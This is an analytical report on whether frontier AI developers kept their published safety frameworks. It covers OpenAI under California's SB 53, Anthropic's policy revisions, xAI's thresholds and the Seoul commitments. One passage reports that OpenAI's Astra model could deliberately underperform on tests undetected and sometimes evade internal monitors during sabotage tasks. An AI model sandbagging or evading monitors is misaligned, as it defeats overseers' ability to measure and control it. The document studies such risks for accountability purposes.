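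The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow its own framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the June preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or Astra. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, as it had also written when it introduced the newer document. None of the six changes OpenAI logged to Astra's system card by September 29 added risk tiers.

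The accusation holds if the Frontier Governance Framework governed Astra and required OpenAI to publish a tier for it. The first condition is easy to show, because OpenAI presents the document as its framework under the California law. The second has to be inferred from several sentences, since no single one commits OpenAI to publishing each model's tier. Under the framework, OpenAI reviews the tiers for each category, documents the results of its assessment in a model report, and publishes "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reporting at launch. If the results include the tier and the published details include the main results, OpenAI had to publish Astra's tier.

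OpenAI is right only if at least one of those steps is wrong. It could argue that "details" need not include the tier, or that tiers were not "appropriate and practicable" for these models. It could also say that the tiers appear in another report, and prove it by producing that report. Its public statement suggests a broader defence, that the newer document only explains practices defined in the older one. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to designate the newer document as the framework that California requires it to follow.

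Much of the missing information is available under another name, because OpenAI reused definitions from one document in the other.

| Category in the Frontier Governance Framework | Tiers it sets out | Closest category in the Preparedness Framework | Can a reader work out Astra's tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Three | Cybersecurity, whose "Critical" level has almost the same wording as Tier 3 | Yes, Tier 3 |
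| CBRN | Three | Biological and chemical, whose "High" and "Critical" levels match Tiers 2 and 3 | From its biological and chemical rating, but not for nuclear or radiological threats |
| Loss of control | Three, mostly "exploratory" | AI self-improvement, which covers only part of the risk | No |
| Harmful manipulation | None | None | There is no tier to assign |

The omission matters most for loss of control. In OpenAI's scheme, a Tier 2 model handles long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert. It can also reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. When they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could also "sometimes" evade internal monitors. Readers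 might disagree about whether "sometimes" is close enough to "reliably" to put Astra at Tier 2 rather than Tier 1. Publishing a tier would at least have committed OpenAI to an answer that others could check.

The Midas Project's case is therefore strongest on loss of control, although it is weakened somewhat because OpenAI called most of those tiers exploratory. OpenAI left out the label for cyber offense but published an equivalent rating. The Midas Project has hardly any case on harmful manipulation. Forlini writes that the framework promises a tier from one to three in every category, but OpenAI set out no tiers for manipulation and called its approach exploratory. A critic who quoted only the news report would accuse OpenAI of withholding a tier it had never defined.

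The older framework, dated April 2025, raises a separate question about Astra. In it, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical level in cybersecurity until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Astra reached that level. According to its system card, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, encrypted the saved copies of the model, monitored its activity and paused any work that did not yet comply. Whether these steps kept the promise depends on whether the April 2025 wording still applied and whether OpenAI had specified the Critical standard before it continued development.

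### GPT-5.3-Codex and a condition in the next column

An earlier dispute concerned a single row of a table. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, the first launch to get that rating, and "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI could not be certain that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

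A table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists the risks associated with a High rating in one column and the safeguards that should follow in the next. The safeguards include protections against misalignment, meaning measures to catch a model that deceives its developer or works against its developer's intentions. OpenAI requires these protections for "large-scale internal deployment", and the safeguards column contains no further condition.

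The condition OpenAI relied on appears in the risk column, which describes two dangers. One is that the model could automate and scale up cyberattacks. The other is that a model might get around OpenAI's own controls, such as monitoring, but OpenAI introduces this danger with the phrase "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", which means the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

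The Midas Project argued that the High rating alone required the misalignment safeguards, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the safety report released with the model. The company read the wording as requiring the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, though it conceded that it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project doubted the finding because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

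OpenAI's reading has more support in the table than its critics allowed. The safeguards column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk in the column beside it. Misalignment safeguards make most sense as a response to the risk of a model escaping its controls, which OpenAI tied to autonomy. But the safeguard itself begins with "Require", and the only condition it mentions is large-scale internal deployment. A second condition would naturally have gone there if OpenAI wanted one.

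Several outsiders found the wording clear. Gallagher cites Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher. Nolan quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that the California Assembly lists as a sponsor of SB 53. These outsiders are informed but not a random sample, and most had criticised AI companies before.

Contract lawyers resolve such cases by reading a doubtful term against the party that wrote it. The same approach suits safety pledges, because only OpenAI could have fixed the wording, and it could have done so at any time. By that test, the Midas Project's reading is better. OpenAI's clarification does not change this, because the company issued it with the model, too late for anyone to rely on it or object to it beforehand.

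Even so, the better reading does not prove a breach. The safeguard applied to large-scale use inside OpenAI, while most of the argument was about the public release. To prove a breach, the Midas Project would have to show that OpenAI's staff or systems were using the model at scale without the protections, and outsiders rarely have that information.

In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). By September, OpenAI was citing both Astra's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously" as the reasons its framework required safeguards for internal use. That is consistent with its February reading, although a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development in any case.

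### What developers changed

In July 2026 the NPR programme Here & Now reported that leading AI companies had backed away from earlier safety commitments. WBUR published the item as *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The study is the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI.

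The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the evidence was public, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades. No company scored above a C+.

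The reviewers found that four companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger limits. This finding does not show how many clauses changed or whether any of the four broke a rule while it was in force. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. The index is good evidence that well-informed critics think the promises have become weaker, but someone judging an alleged breach would still have to compare the versions of the pledge.

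For Anthropic, the comparison is between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 replaced the old pause pledge with what the Future of Life Institute's reviewers describe as "consideration" of a pause, which depends on what competitors do. The most demanding safeguards are now only recommendations to the industry. The reviewers gave Anthropic credit for outside reviews of its new risk reports and for third-party checks on whether it follows its procedures. A critic can use the old pause pledge, including its escape clause, to judge Anthropic's conduct in January 2026 but not in April.

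OpenAI has loosened some commitments and added others. One of the institute's reviewers objected that the updated Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour. In May 2026, OpenAI added promises by publishing the Frontier Governance Framework. It covers loss of control and harmful manipulation, which are not among the categories OpenAI tracks most closely under the Preparedness Framework. It also commits OpenAI to explaining material updates in a published change log.

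xAI, the company behind the Grok models, is the hardest of these developers to hold to a text. It published a draft framework in February 2025 that Gallagher says consisted largely of placeholders. In July it released Grok 4 without a model card. Other developers commonly publish one at launch, but a custom among competitors is not a promise by xAI. To call the omission a breach, a critic would need words that bound xAI in July 2025, and a draft full of placeholders is a poor place to look for them. The Seoul commitments are a better one.

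A fuller framework followed in August 2025. By Gallagher's account, it barred xAI from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI said the threshold did not apply to coding models. Gallagher replies that the danger is arguably greater when models act on their own, as coding models do. That may well be true, but it concerns what the rule should cover, and whether xAI broke the rule depends on whether the framework exempted coding models. If it did not, this is one of the clearer breaches on record, because the rule set a numerical limit and was only a week old.

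By the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers were complaining that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to deployment decisions. This seems to contradict Gallagher's account of a rule that barred deployment, but the two may be describing different versions of xAI's framework, which the company had updated in the meantime.

### When the rule changes before the act

Suppose Larkfield's policy requires a month of outside testing. On March 10 Larkfield shortens the requirement to a week, and on March 20, after a week of testing, it releases a model. It has complied with the policy in force on the day of release, but many people would still feel cheated.

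They have a serious argument, because a promise that its maker can cancel as soon as it becomes burdensome gives other people very little assurance. A pledge to pause is meant to hold even when pausing hurts the company. People also rely on these pledges. Some engineers join a company because of its safety policy, and lawmakers in California and New York built their rules around the companies' own frameworks. Gallagher quotes a 2024 warning by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". If that warning is right, calling each rewrite a lawful revision would excuse the conduct that the pledges were supposed to prevent.

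The first argument for treating the change as a lawful revision is that developers reserve the right, in the text of their frameworks, to revise them, so nobody who read one could think it was permanent. Even Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project and has accused OpenAI of several breaches, accepts this. Nolan quotes his summary of SB 53, under which a company chooses a plan and is honest about it, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it".

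Another argument for allowing revisions, which Anthropic used to defend its own, is that a company that cannot change a strict rule may be tempted to skew its test results instead. Outsiders can spot a rewritten rule much more easily than a skewed test. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, thought this pressure was real but did not believe the company had made unreasonable decisions because of it. If every weakening counted as a breach, developers would also have good reason to write vaguer rules in the first place.

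It is better to treat a revision like Larkfield's as a separate fault, under its own rule about notice and reasons. A finding of breach is useful because strangers can check it against a text. If breach also covered lawful changes that people resent, observers would again have to rely on their own sense of what the developer owed. Under a notice rule, they could check whether the developer published the change before relying on it, identified what had become weaker, explained why, and kept the old version available. Larkfield could fail all of these tests without breaching its testing policy, and its customers could reasonably trust it less.

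Existing promises about notice are weak. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI presents material updates to board-level bodies for oversight and publishes the changes, with its justifications, within 30 days of making them. It could therefore loosen a rule, release a model the next day and explain the change four weeks later without breaking this promise. By then its staff and customers would have lost the chance to object while the decision was still open.

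An if-then commitment binds a developer in the version in force when the condition came true, even if the developer has replaced that version by the day of release. Otherwise a developer could wait for each test result before deciding whether to be bound. Suppose that on March 5 the outside team gets Larkfield's model to give the dangerous coaching, and the policy in force that day requires Larkfield to delay the release and repair the safeguards. If Larkfield deletes the requirement on March 10 and releases the model on March 20 without repairing the safeguards, it has broken its promise, because the duty arose on March 5.

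A notice rule should delay only changes that loosen a policy, because a developer that discovers a new danger should be able to tighten its policy the same day. Developers would then be tempted to present loosening as clarification, as critics say OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex, and someone would have to decide whether a change loosened the policy or only clarified it. OpenAI's own legal department oversees the process for changing the Frontier Governance Framework.

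## Comparing where developers draw the line

Two developers can get the same result on the same test and still have different duties, because each wrote its own threshold. Conduct that would break one developer's promise may therefore not break another's. The frameworks look more alike than they are because they share much of their vocabulary, including "severe", "significant" and "uplift".

### Six questions about a threshold

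The largest developers' safety pledges all cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and automated AI research, in which models do the work of the people who build them.

Where a developer draws the line also depends on the actor it imagines misusing the model, since a model might help a biology student a great deal but a professor hardly at all. OpenAI's two frameworks differ here even where they describe the same cyber capability in nearly the same words. The Preparedness Framework names no actor for the High level, while the matching tier of the Frontier Governance Framework adds that the model gives substantial help "to small organizations". A model that was useful only to a large intelligence agency might therefore meet the first definition but not the second.

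Uplift means help beyond what the actor could have managed anyway, so a developer also has to choose a baseline. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a novice with the model to one with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The measured uplift can depend heavily on this choice. Suppose 5 novices in 100 complete a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task with 2021 tools, 15 complete it with AI models already on sale, and 20 complete it with a new model. The new model adds 15 successes against the first baseline but only 5 against the second. A developer that always used models already on sale as the baseline could release a long series of models, each slightly more helpful than the last, and never record a large uplift.

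Thresholds also differ in whether they concern capability or outcome. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) classifies OpenAI's cyber thresholds as capability tests, which depend on what a model can do, and Google DeepMind's as an outcome test, which depends on how much extra harm to expect. One model can therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's threshold. Suppose a developer builds a model that can break into a well-defended company network unaided. The model's capability is the same whether the developer offers it to everyone or only to fifty vetted banks, but the expected harm is far lower if only the banks have it. An outcome test is closer to what people care about, but it is harder for outsiders to apply because they would have to estimate how many users will attempt an attack and how often those attacks will succeed.

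Test results alone rarely settle the matter, so it is important to know who decides. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On September 1, it announced that it believed Astra had reached that level. OpenAI made both judgments itself. Its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. The gap between the two dates matters less than it might, because OpenAI's framework calls for extra safeguards during development as soon as the company forecasts that a model will reach Critical.

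Finally, a reader should check what the developer must do once a model crosses the threshold. Two developers could set the same threshold, but one might commit to a halt and the other to publishing a report.

### The three largest developers side by side

Even a recent comparison may rest on outdated policy texts. Anterola and colleagues dated theirs July 20, 2026, but quoted version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Version 3.4 had taken effect on July 8, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2. The updates between those versions changed the thresholds for new biological weapons once and for automated AI research twice. They did not add a cyber threshold, so the July comparison is still right about that.

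The relevant text for OpenAI is version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported on August 18, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way, but OpenAI does not seem to have published it yet. In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Astra apparently reached that level before the update. OpenAI had only stated an expectation, so it did not break a promise, but it handled its first Critical model under rules it had planned to replace.

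The entries for Google DeepMind below come from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, dated September 2025. Google may have revised it since, and anyone judging a later action should look for the version in force at the time.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber:** threshold | None | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically. Critical: does so with unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or invents and carries out new attacks from a broad goal | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
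| Actor and baseline | None | Neither stated | No actor stated; a world without generative AI |
| Type of test | None | Capability | Outcome |
| What follows | Nothing under this policy | High: security controls and safeguards against misuse and misalignment. Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Internal review of a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before external launch |
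| **Biological and chemical:** threshold | Significant help in making or obtaining, and using, known kinds of weapon; or replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | High: meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat without human help | Help in reference scenarios that adds expected harm at severe scale |
| Actor and baseline | People with basic technical backgrounds, no baseline date; for new weapons, a well-funded team compared with one using 2023 AI models | Novices with basic relevant training, compared with 2021 tools; for Critical, experts or the model alone | Actors with low to medium resources |
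| Type of test | Capability | Capability | Outcome |
| What follows | Keep current protections; for new weapons, extend them to more uses and advise policymakers | High: security controls, and misuse safeguards before external release. Critical: halt, as above | Safety case review before external launch |
| **Automated AI research:** threshold | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: equal to giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the usual time for several months | AI has sped up progress well beyond historical rates; or a model could automate any Google AI research team at similar cost |
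| Baseline | Progress without significant AI contributions | Researchers and pace of progress in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Type of test | Both | Both | Both |
| What follows | Security research, monitoring of internal AI work, alignment tests and an externally reviewed Risk Report | High: security controls. Critical: halt, as above | Safety case review, including for large-scale internal use |
| **Who decides** | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |

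In cyber, OpenAI's High level and Google's single threshold describe roughly the same harm, and Anterola and colleagues think developers could agree on a shared rule there. Neither Google nor Anthropic has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical level.

At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic also puts its Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of judgment calls about what the policy means, so an outside critic who reads a clause differently is disagreeing with the person Anthropic appointed to interpret it.

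### Small differences in wording

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar lower thresholds for biological weapons. Both concern someone with a little scientific training who wants to make a known kind of weapon. But Anthropic's refers to people who could make or obtain a weapon and also deploy it, while OpenAI's refers only to creating one. If Larkfield's model could coach novices through growing a dangerous virus but couldn't help them spread it, the model would cross OpenAI's threshold and arguably not Anthropic's.

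Anthropic and OpenAI also describe the novice differently. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate STEM degree, while OpenAI's novice has a basic "relevant" background. A model that could help biology graduates but not computer science graduates would fit OpenAI's description, but it is debatable whether it would fit Anthropic's.

Both thresholds also depend on an undefined amount of help, which Anthropic calls "significant" and OpenAI calls "meaningful". Anthropic kept its wording in the February 2026 rewrite. It has admitted that its thresholds were ambiguous, but it was referring mainly to biology.

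Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons, revised in May 2026, is more exact. It now describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model must be able to replace a kind of specialist of whom there are only a few hundred in the world, and the weapon must be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. These details would settle many arguments about what Anthropic meant, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

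Automated AI research is easier to quantify, but the developers have chosen different thresholds. Anthropic's includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress, which it defines as two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and better algorithms normally made training 9 times more effective in a year, doubled progress would make it about 81 times more effective. OpenAI's Critical level includes a fivefold speed-up, such as making an advance like that from its o1 model to its o3 model in about four weeks. If automation tripled Larkfield's rate of progress, Larkfield would cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. This comparison is rough because Anthropic measures overall capabilities, while OpenAI measures the time between generations of models.

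A harder case is one where AI tools do a great deal of research but other obstacles keep progress at its old pace. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that this would not count as a doubling, even if progress would have been far slower without the tools. Under OpenAI's rule it could still count as High, because that level depends on how much help each researcher gets, not on the resulting pace. Anthropic wrote in the same update that its threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It has good reason to keep improving the definition, but each revision gives observers another version to check.

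### How much the frameworks commit developers to

METR's December 2025 count shows how widely developers have adopted the basic parts of a framework. For instance, nine of the twelve policies specified how often to run evaluations. But METR cautioned that "each policy is unique", and its count does not show whether a model that crosses one developer's threshold would also cross another's.

In the same month, the risk management organisation SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a stricter assessment of twelve frameworks. The researchers scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practice in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how developers identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. The researchers published each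 of the 780 scores with supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so that readers could check their judgments.

Of the twelve developers, Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice any of the twelve had on each criterion would score 54%. Developers could therefore triple the median score by copying their competitors, which helps answer the complaint that the criteria apply the standards of nuclear power to a young industry. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest for governance, at 20% and 75%. It was narrowest for risk analysis, at 17% and 39%, perhaps because nobody yet knows how to do that well for AI.

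The main finding for anyone judging an alleged breach is that most developers used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including pausing development. Many promised to develop safeguards later instead of naming them in advance. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues concluded that such wording makes it difficult to predict what a company will do, assess whether its planned response is adequate, or determine whether it has kept its commitments. They suggest that the frameworks may be more useful for a company's own planning than for outsiders trying to hold it to account. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but the researchers note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

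The percentages do not directly measure how easily an outsider could detect a breach. A framework loses marks for every topic it omits, so one containing only a precise numerical rule, such as xAI's limit on how often a model may lie in testing, would score very badly even though anyone could tell whether the developer had kept the rule. A long framework that gives the developer wide discretion could score better and be nearly impossible to break. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves subjective judgment, that they assessed the presence of commitments and not their quality, and that what a company writes may differ from what it does. Some of the team had helped devise the framework they used as a benchmark, and graders with other priorities might have produced a different ranking.

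The scores are also a year old. Anthropic's 34% is for the policy it had before the February 2026 rewrite, so it doesn't apply to version 3.4.

### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Two models from April 2026 were subject to different requirements because only one of their developers, OpenAI, had a threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed an entire simulated attack on a computer network in 2 of 10 runs. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity, and its framework requires safeguards at that level. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs, but Anthropic's policy imposed no comparable duty.

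With ten runs each, two models that both had a 40% chance of success per run would differ by four or more successes in about 11% of comparisons. The results are therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview was the better attacker, but they give no reason to think it was less dangerous than the model for which a rule did apply. A simulation also cannot show how a model would fare against a company that is actively defending itself, though Anterola and colleagues regard a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network as the best public proxy for the abilities that cyber thresholds describe.

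Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on April 2 and was in force for most of that month. The February rewrite is partly responsible for the missing rule, because it removed Version 2.2's cyber category, which covered models that could "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". But that category was not yet a working rule, since Anthropic had written in Version 2.2 that the exact threshold and the required safeguards were "not clear at present".

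Even so, critics would have had a stronger argument under the older policy. The summary of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still included Anthropic's general commitment to adequate safeguards for models capable of catastrophic harm. A critic could have argued that this commitment covered a model able to attack networks by itself, even without a cyber threshold, although Anthropic could fairly have replied by citing the line that said the threshold was unsettled. By April, Anthropic had replaced the commitment, so critics could no longer make that argument.

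Although it had no rule requiring it to do so, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general release. It gave the model to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that the partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities but that the reduction in cyber risk was not yet sufficient. OpenAI's framework permits the general release of a High model once its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic therefore restricted access more than OpenAI's rule would have required.

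Anthropic has since taken other precautions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported on November 30 that the company was postponing a new model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January. No cyber threshold in the voluntary policy required the delay, though Anthropic's separate row on misaligned models could be relevant if the concern was that the model itself might hack without permission.

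Anthropic allowed for decisions of this kind in version 3.1, stating in its notes on the update that it remained free to pause development even when its policy did not require it. Such freedom is valuable if the company uses it well. But if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, outsiders could have criticized the decision on its merits, as reckless, but could not have called it a breach. Its partners had no published rule from which to predict that it would restrict the release. A complaint under California law would have had to rest on Anthropic's separate compliance framework.

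### Duties that depend on rivals

Some clauses make a developer's duties depend on what its competitors do, so an observer needs facts about several companies to judge one of them.

OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its safeguard requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

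The duty to acknowledge the change is the easiest of these to check. If OpenAI lowered a requirement on these grounds without announcing it, that would be a clear breach, even if the lower requirement was sensible. Outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether the overall risk had increased.

Stelling and colleagues worry that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits this danger but does not remove it. If Larkfield and a rival called Norcott both adopted OpenAI's clause, neither could use the other's weak safeguards to justify weaker ones, since each must remain the more protective of the two. But if a third company released an equally capable model with almost no safeguards, both could lower their own to just above that company's level, as long as they judged the added risk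 to be small.

Anthropic's clauses instead mostly add duties when conditions are favourable. They are in an appendix to version 3.4 and cover three situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or release.

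These commitments cover less than they may appear to. "Highly capable" means a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so neither duty to delay applies to a model that is dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons. One careless competitor with a highly capable model could also release Anthropic from both duties, because Anthropic would not be alone in the lead and could not say that all its competitors are safe.

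Uncertainty has the same effect, because both duties require good evidence about what other companies are building. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell whether a situation applies. Outsiders will usually have even less, and could probably prove a breach only if Anthropic had declared that one of the situations applied, for example in a Risk Report, and then failed to act on it. One procedural rule is easier to use. When the decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with the risks from other developers, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, as well as the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, must approve the Risk Report.

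Google DeepMind has written that its framework would reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". On its own, this describes how well the safeguards would work. A reader would need the surrounding text to determine whether Google's own duties depend on what its rivals do.

Anthropic has a serious reason for these clauses. If a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development, and the world may end up no safer. An unconditional promise to pause might then be a mistake, and a developer that foresees this should say so. But the clauses also mean that outsiders can no longer compare the developer's conduct with a fixed rule.

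### Judging each developer by its own rule

Despite these differences, people can judge each developer against its own commitments, such as OpenAI against what OpenAI promised, whatever Google or Anthropic has written. Vague wording is a bigger obstacle to judging a single company than differences between companies are. Variety may even be useful while the science is young, because developers can try different thresholds and see which ones work.

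Customers, staff and investors usually choose between developers, so punishing one for breaking a promise can reward another that never made it. Larkfield gains $50 million by skipping its promised month of outside testing, and each large customer is worth $2 million to it. Suppose Norcott has never promised or done such testing, and thirty customers leave Larkfield over the broken promise and move to Norcott. Larkfield loses $60 million, so the punishment has made breaking the rule unprofitable. But the customers are now buying from a company that takes the same risk, and Larkfield has learned that it could drop the rule instead. Dropping the rule is cheaper than obeying it if fewer than 25 customers would leave over the weaker policy.

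A developer that makes more precise promises gives its critics more opportunities to catch it breaking them. People can ask whether OpenAI obeyed its halt rule for Astra, but they can't ask the same about Anthropic's cyber models under its voluntary policy. A tally of breaches would therefore partly measure how much each company had promised, and a company could improve its standing by promising less.

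A fair comparison has to consider separately how well a developer follows its own rules, how strict those rules are, and what precautions it actually takes. In April 2026, OpenAI had the firmer cyber rule, but Anthropic restricted its model, Mythos Preview, more tightly than OpenAI's rule would have required. A customer who wants to predict how a developer will treat its next model has reason to value a firm rule, but someone worried about Mythos Preview itself had more reason to care about who could use it.

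Few bystanders will make this comparison, which requires reading at least three long frameworks, finding the current version of each, and noticing that a "basic technical background" differs from a "basic relevant technical background". Many will rely on headlines instead, and a headline that one company has "triggered" its safeguards may make that company sound more dangerous than a competitor whose policy contains no trigger. Anterola and colleagues also fear that when thresholds are hard to compare, a company with weak ones can claim to meet commitments much like everyone else's, which puts pressure on stricter companies to loosen theirs. They propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which would leave each developer free to set a stricter threshold.

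## Testing conduct against the Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024, are the closest thing developers have to a common standard. The British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, announced a single text for all the companies, with a list of their names and a deadline. People can still ask whether each company did what it promised in Seoul, even if they cannot tell whether OpenAI's thresholds are stricter than Google's.

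Some supporters hoped people would use the text this way. In the UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak welcomed so many companies "all agreeing to the same commitments on AI safety". Ben Garfinkel, the director of GovAI, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety".

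### What each clause requires

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archived copy of the full text, which has some opening promises, eight numbered clauses and a few definitions. Anyone can check some of the promises by finding a document and its date. Others are self-defined clauses, whose content each signatory decides. Checking the rest requires judgement, often because of the words "as appropriate", which occur four times in the text.

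| Part | What signatories promised | Kind | Evidence a judge would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the summit in France | Checkable by anyone | The framework and its date |
| Opening | Explain changes of approach in public, with reasons | Checkable by anyone | Old and new versions, and the company's notes on the change |
| Opening | Follow current best practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) and public reporting of capabilities and limitations | Judgement | Model cards, and what other developers did at the time |
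| I | Assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Judgement | Dated test records, and an agreed meaning of "deployment" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and assess whether models have crossed them | Self-defined | The thresholds, the reasons for them, the company's examples and its test results |
| III | Explain how safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds | Self-defined | The text of the framework |
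| IV | Set out what happens at a threshold, and do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below it | Self-defined | The process, and the company's own estimate of the remaining risk |
| V | Keep investing in the ability to do all this | Judgement | Budgets, staffing and research |
| VI | Adhere to clauses I to V, and assign roles and resources | Judgement | Named roles and internal records |
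| VII | Be open about implementation, unless the added risk or loss of commercial secrets would outweigh the benefit to society | Judgement | What the company withheld, and why |
| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess risks and check that the company follows its framework | Checkable by anyone | A public statement, even one that no outsiders take part |

Clause II is partly checkable too. Each company chooses its own thresholds, but anyone can see whether it has set any, explained how it chose them and given specific examples of intolerable risk. METR counted no capability thresholds at Naver, Cohere or NVIDIA, though all three had promised in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The companies might answer that the text also allows thresholds based on estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. A judge would therefore have to check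 whether each company has stated, in any terms, a level at which it considers the risk intolerable.

Clause IV contains the firmest-sounding promise, a commitment not to develop or deploy a dangerous model "at all", but the company itself sets the threshold and assesses whether the remaining risk is below it. An outsider could prove a breach most easily if the company published an assessment that put a model above the threshold and then released the model anyway.

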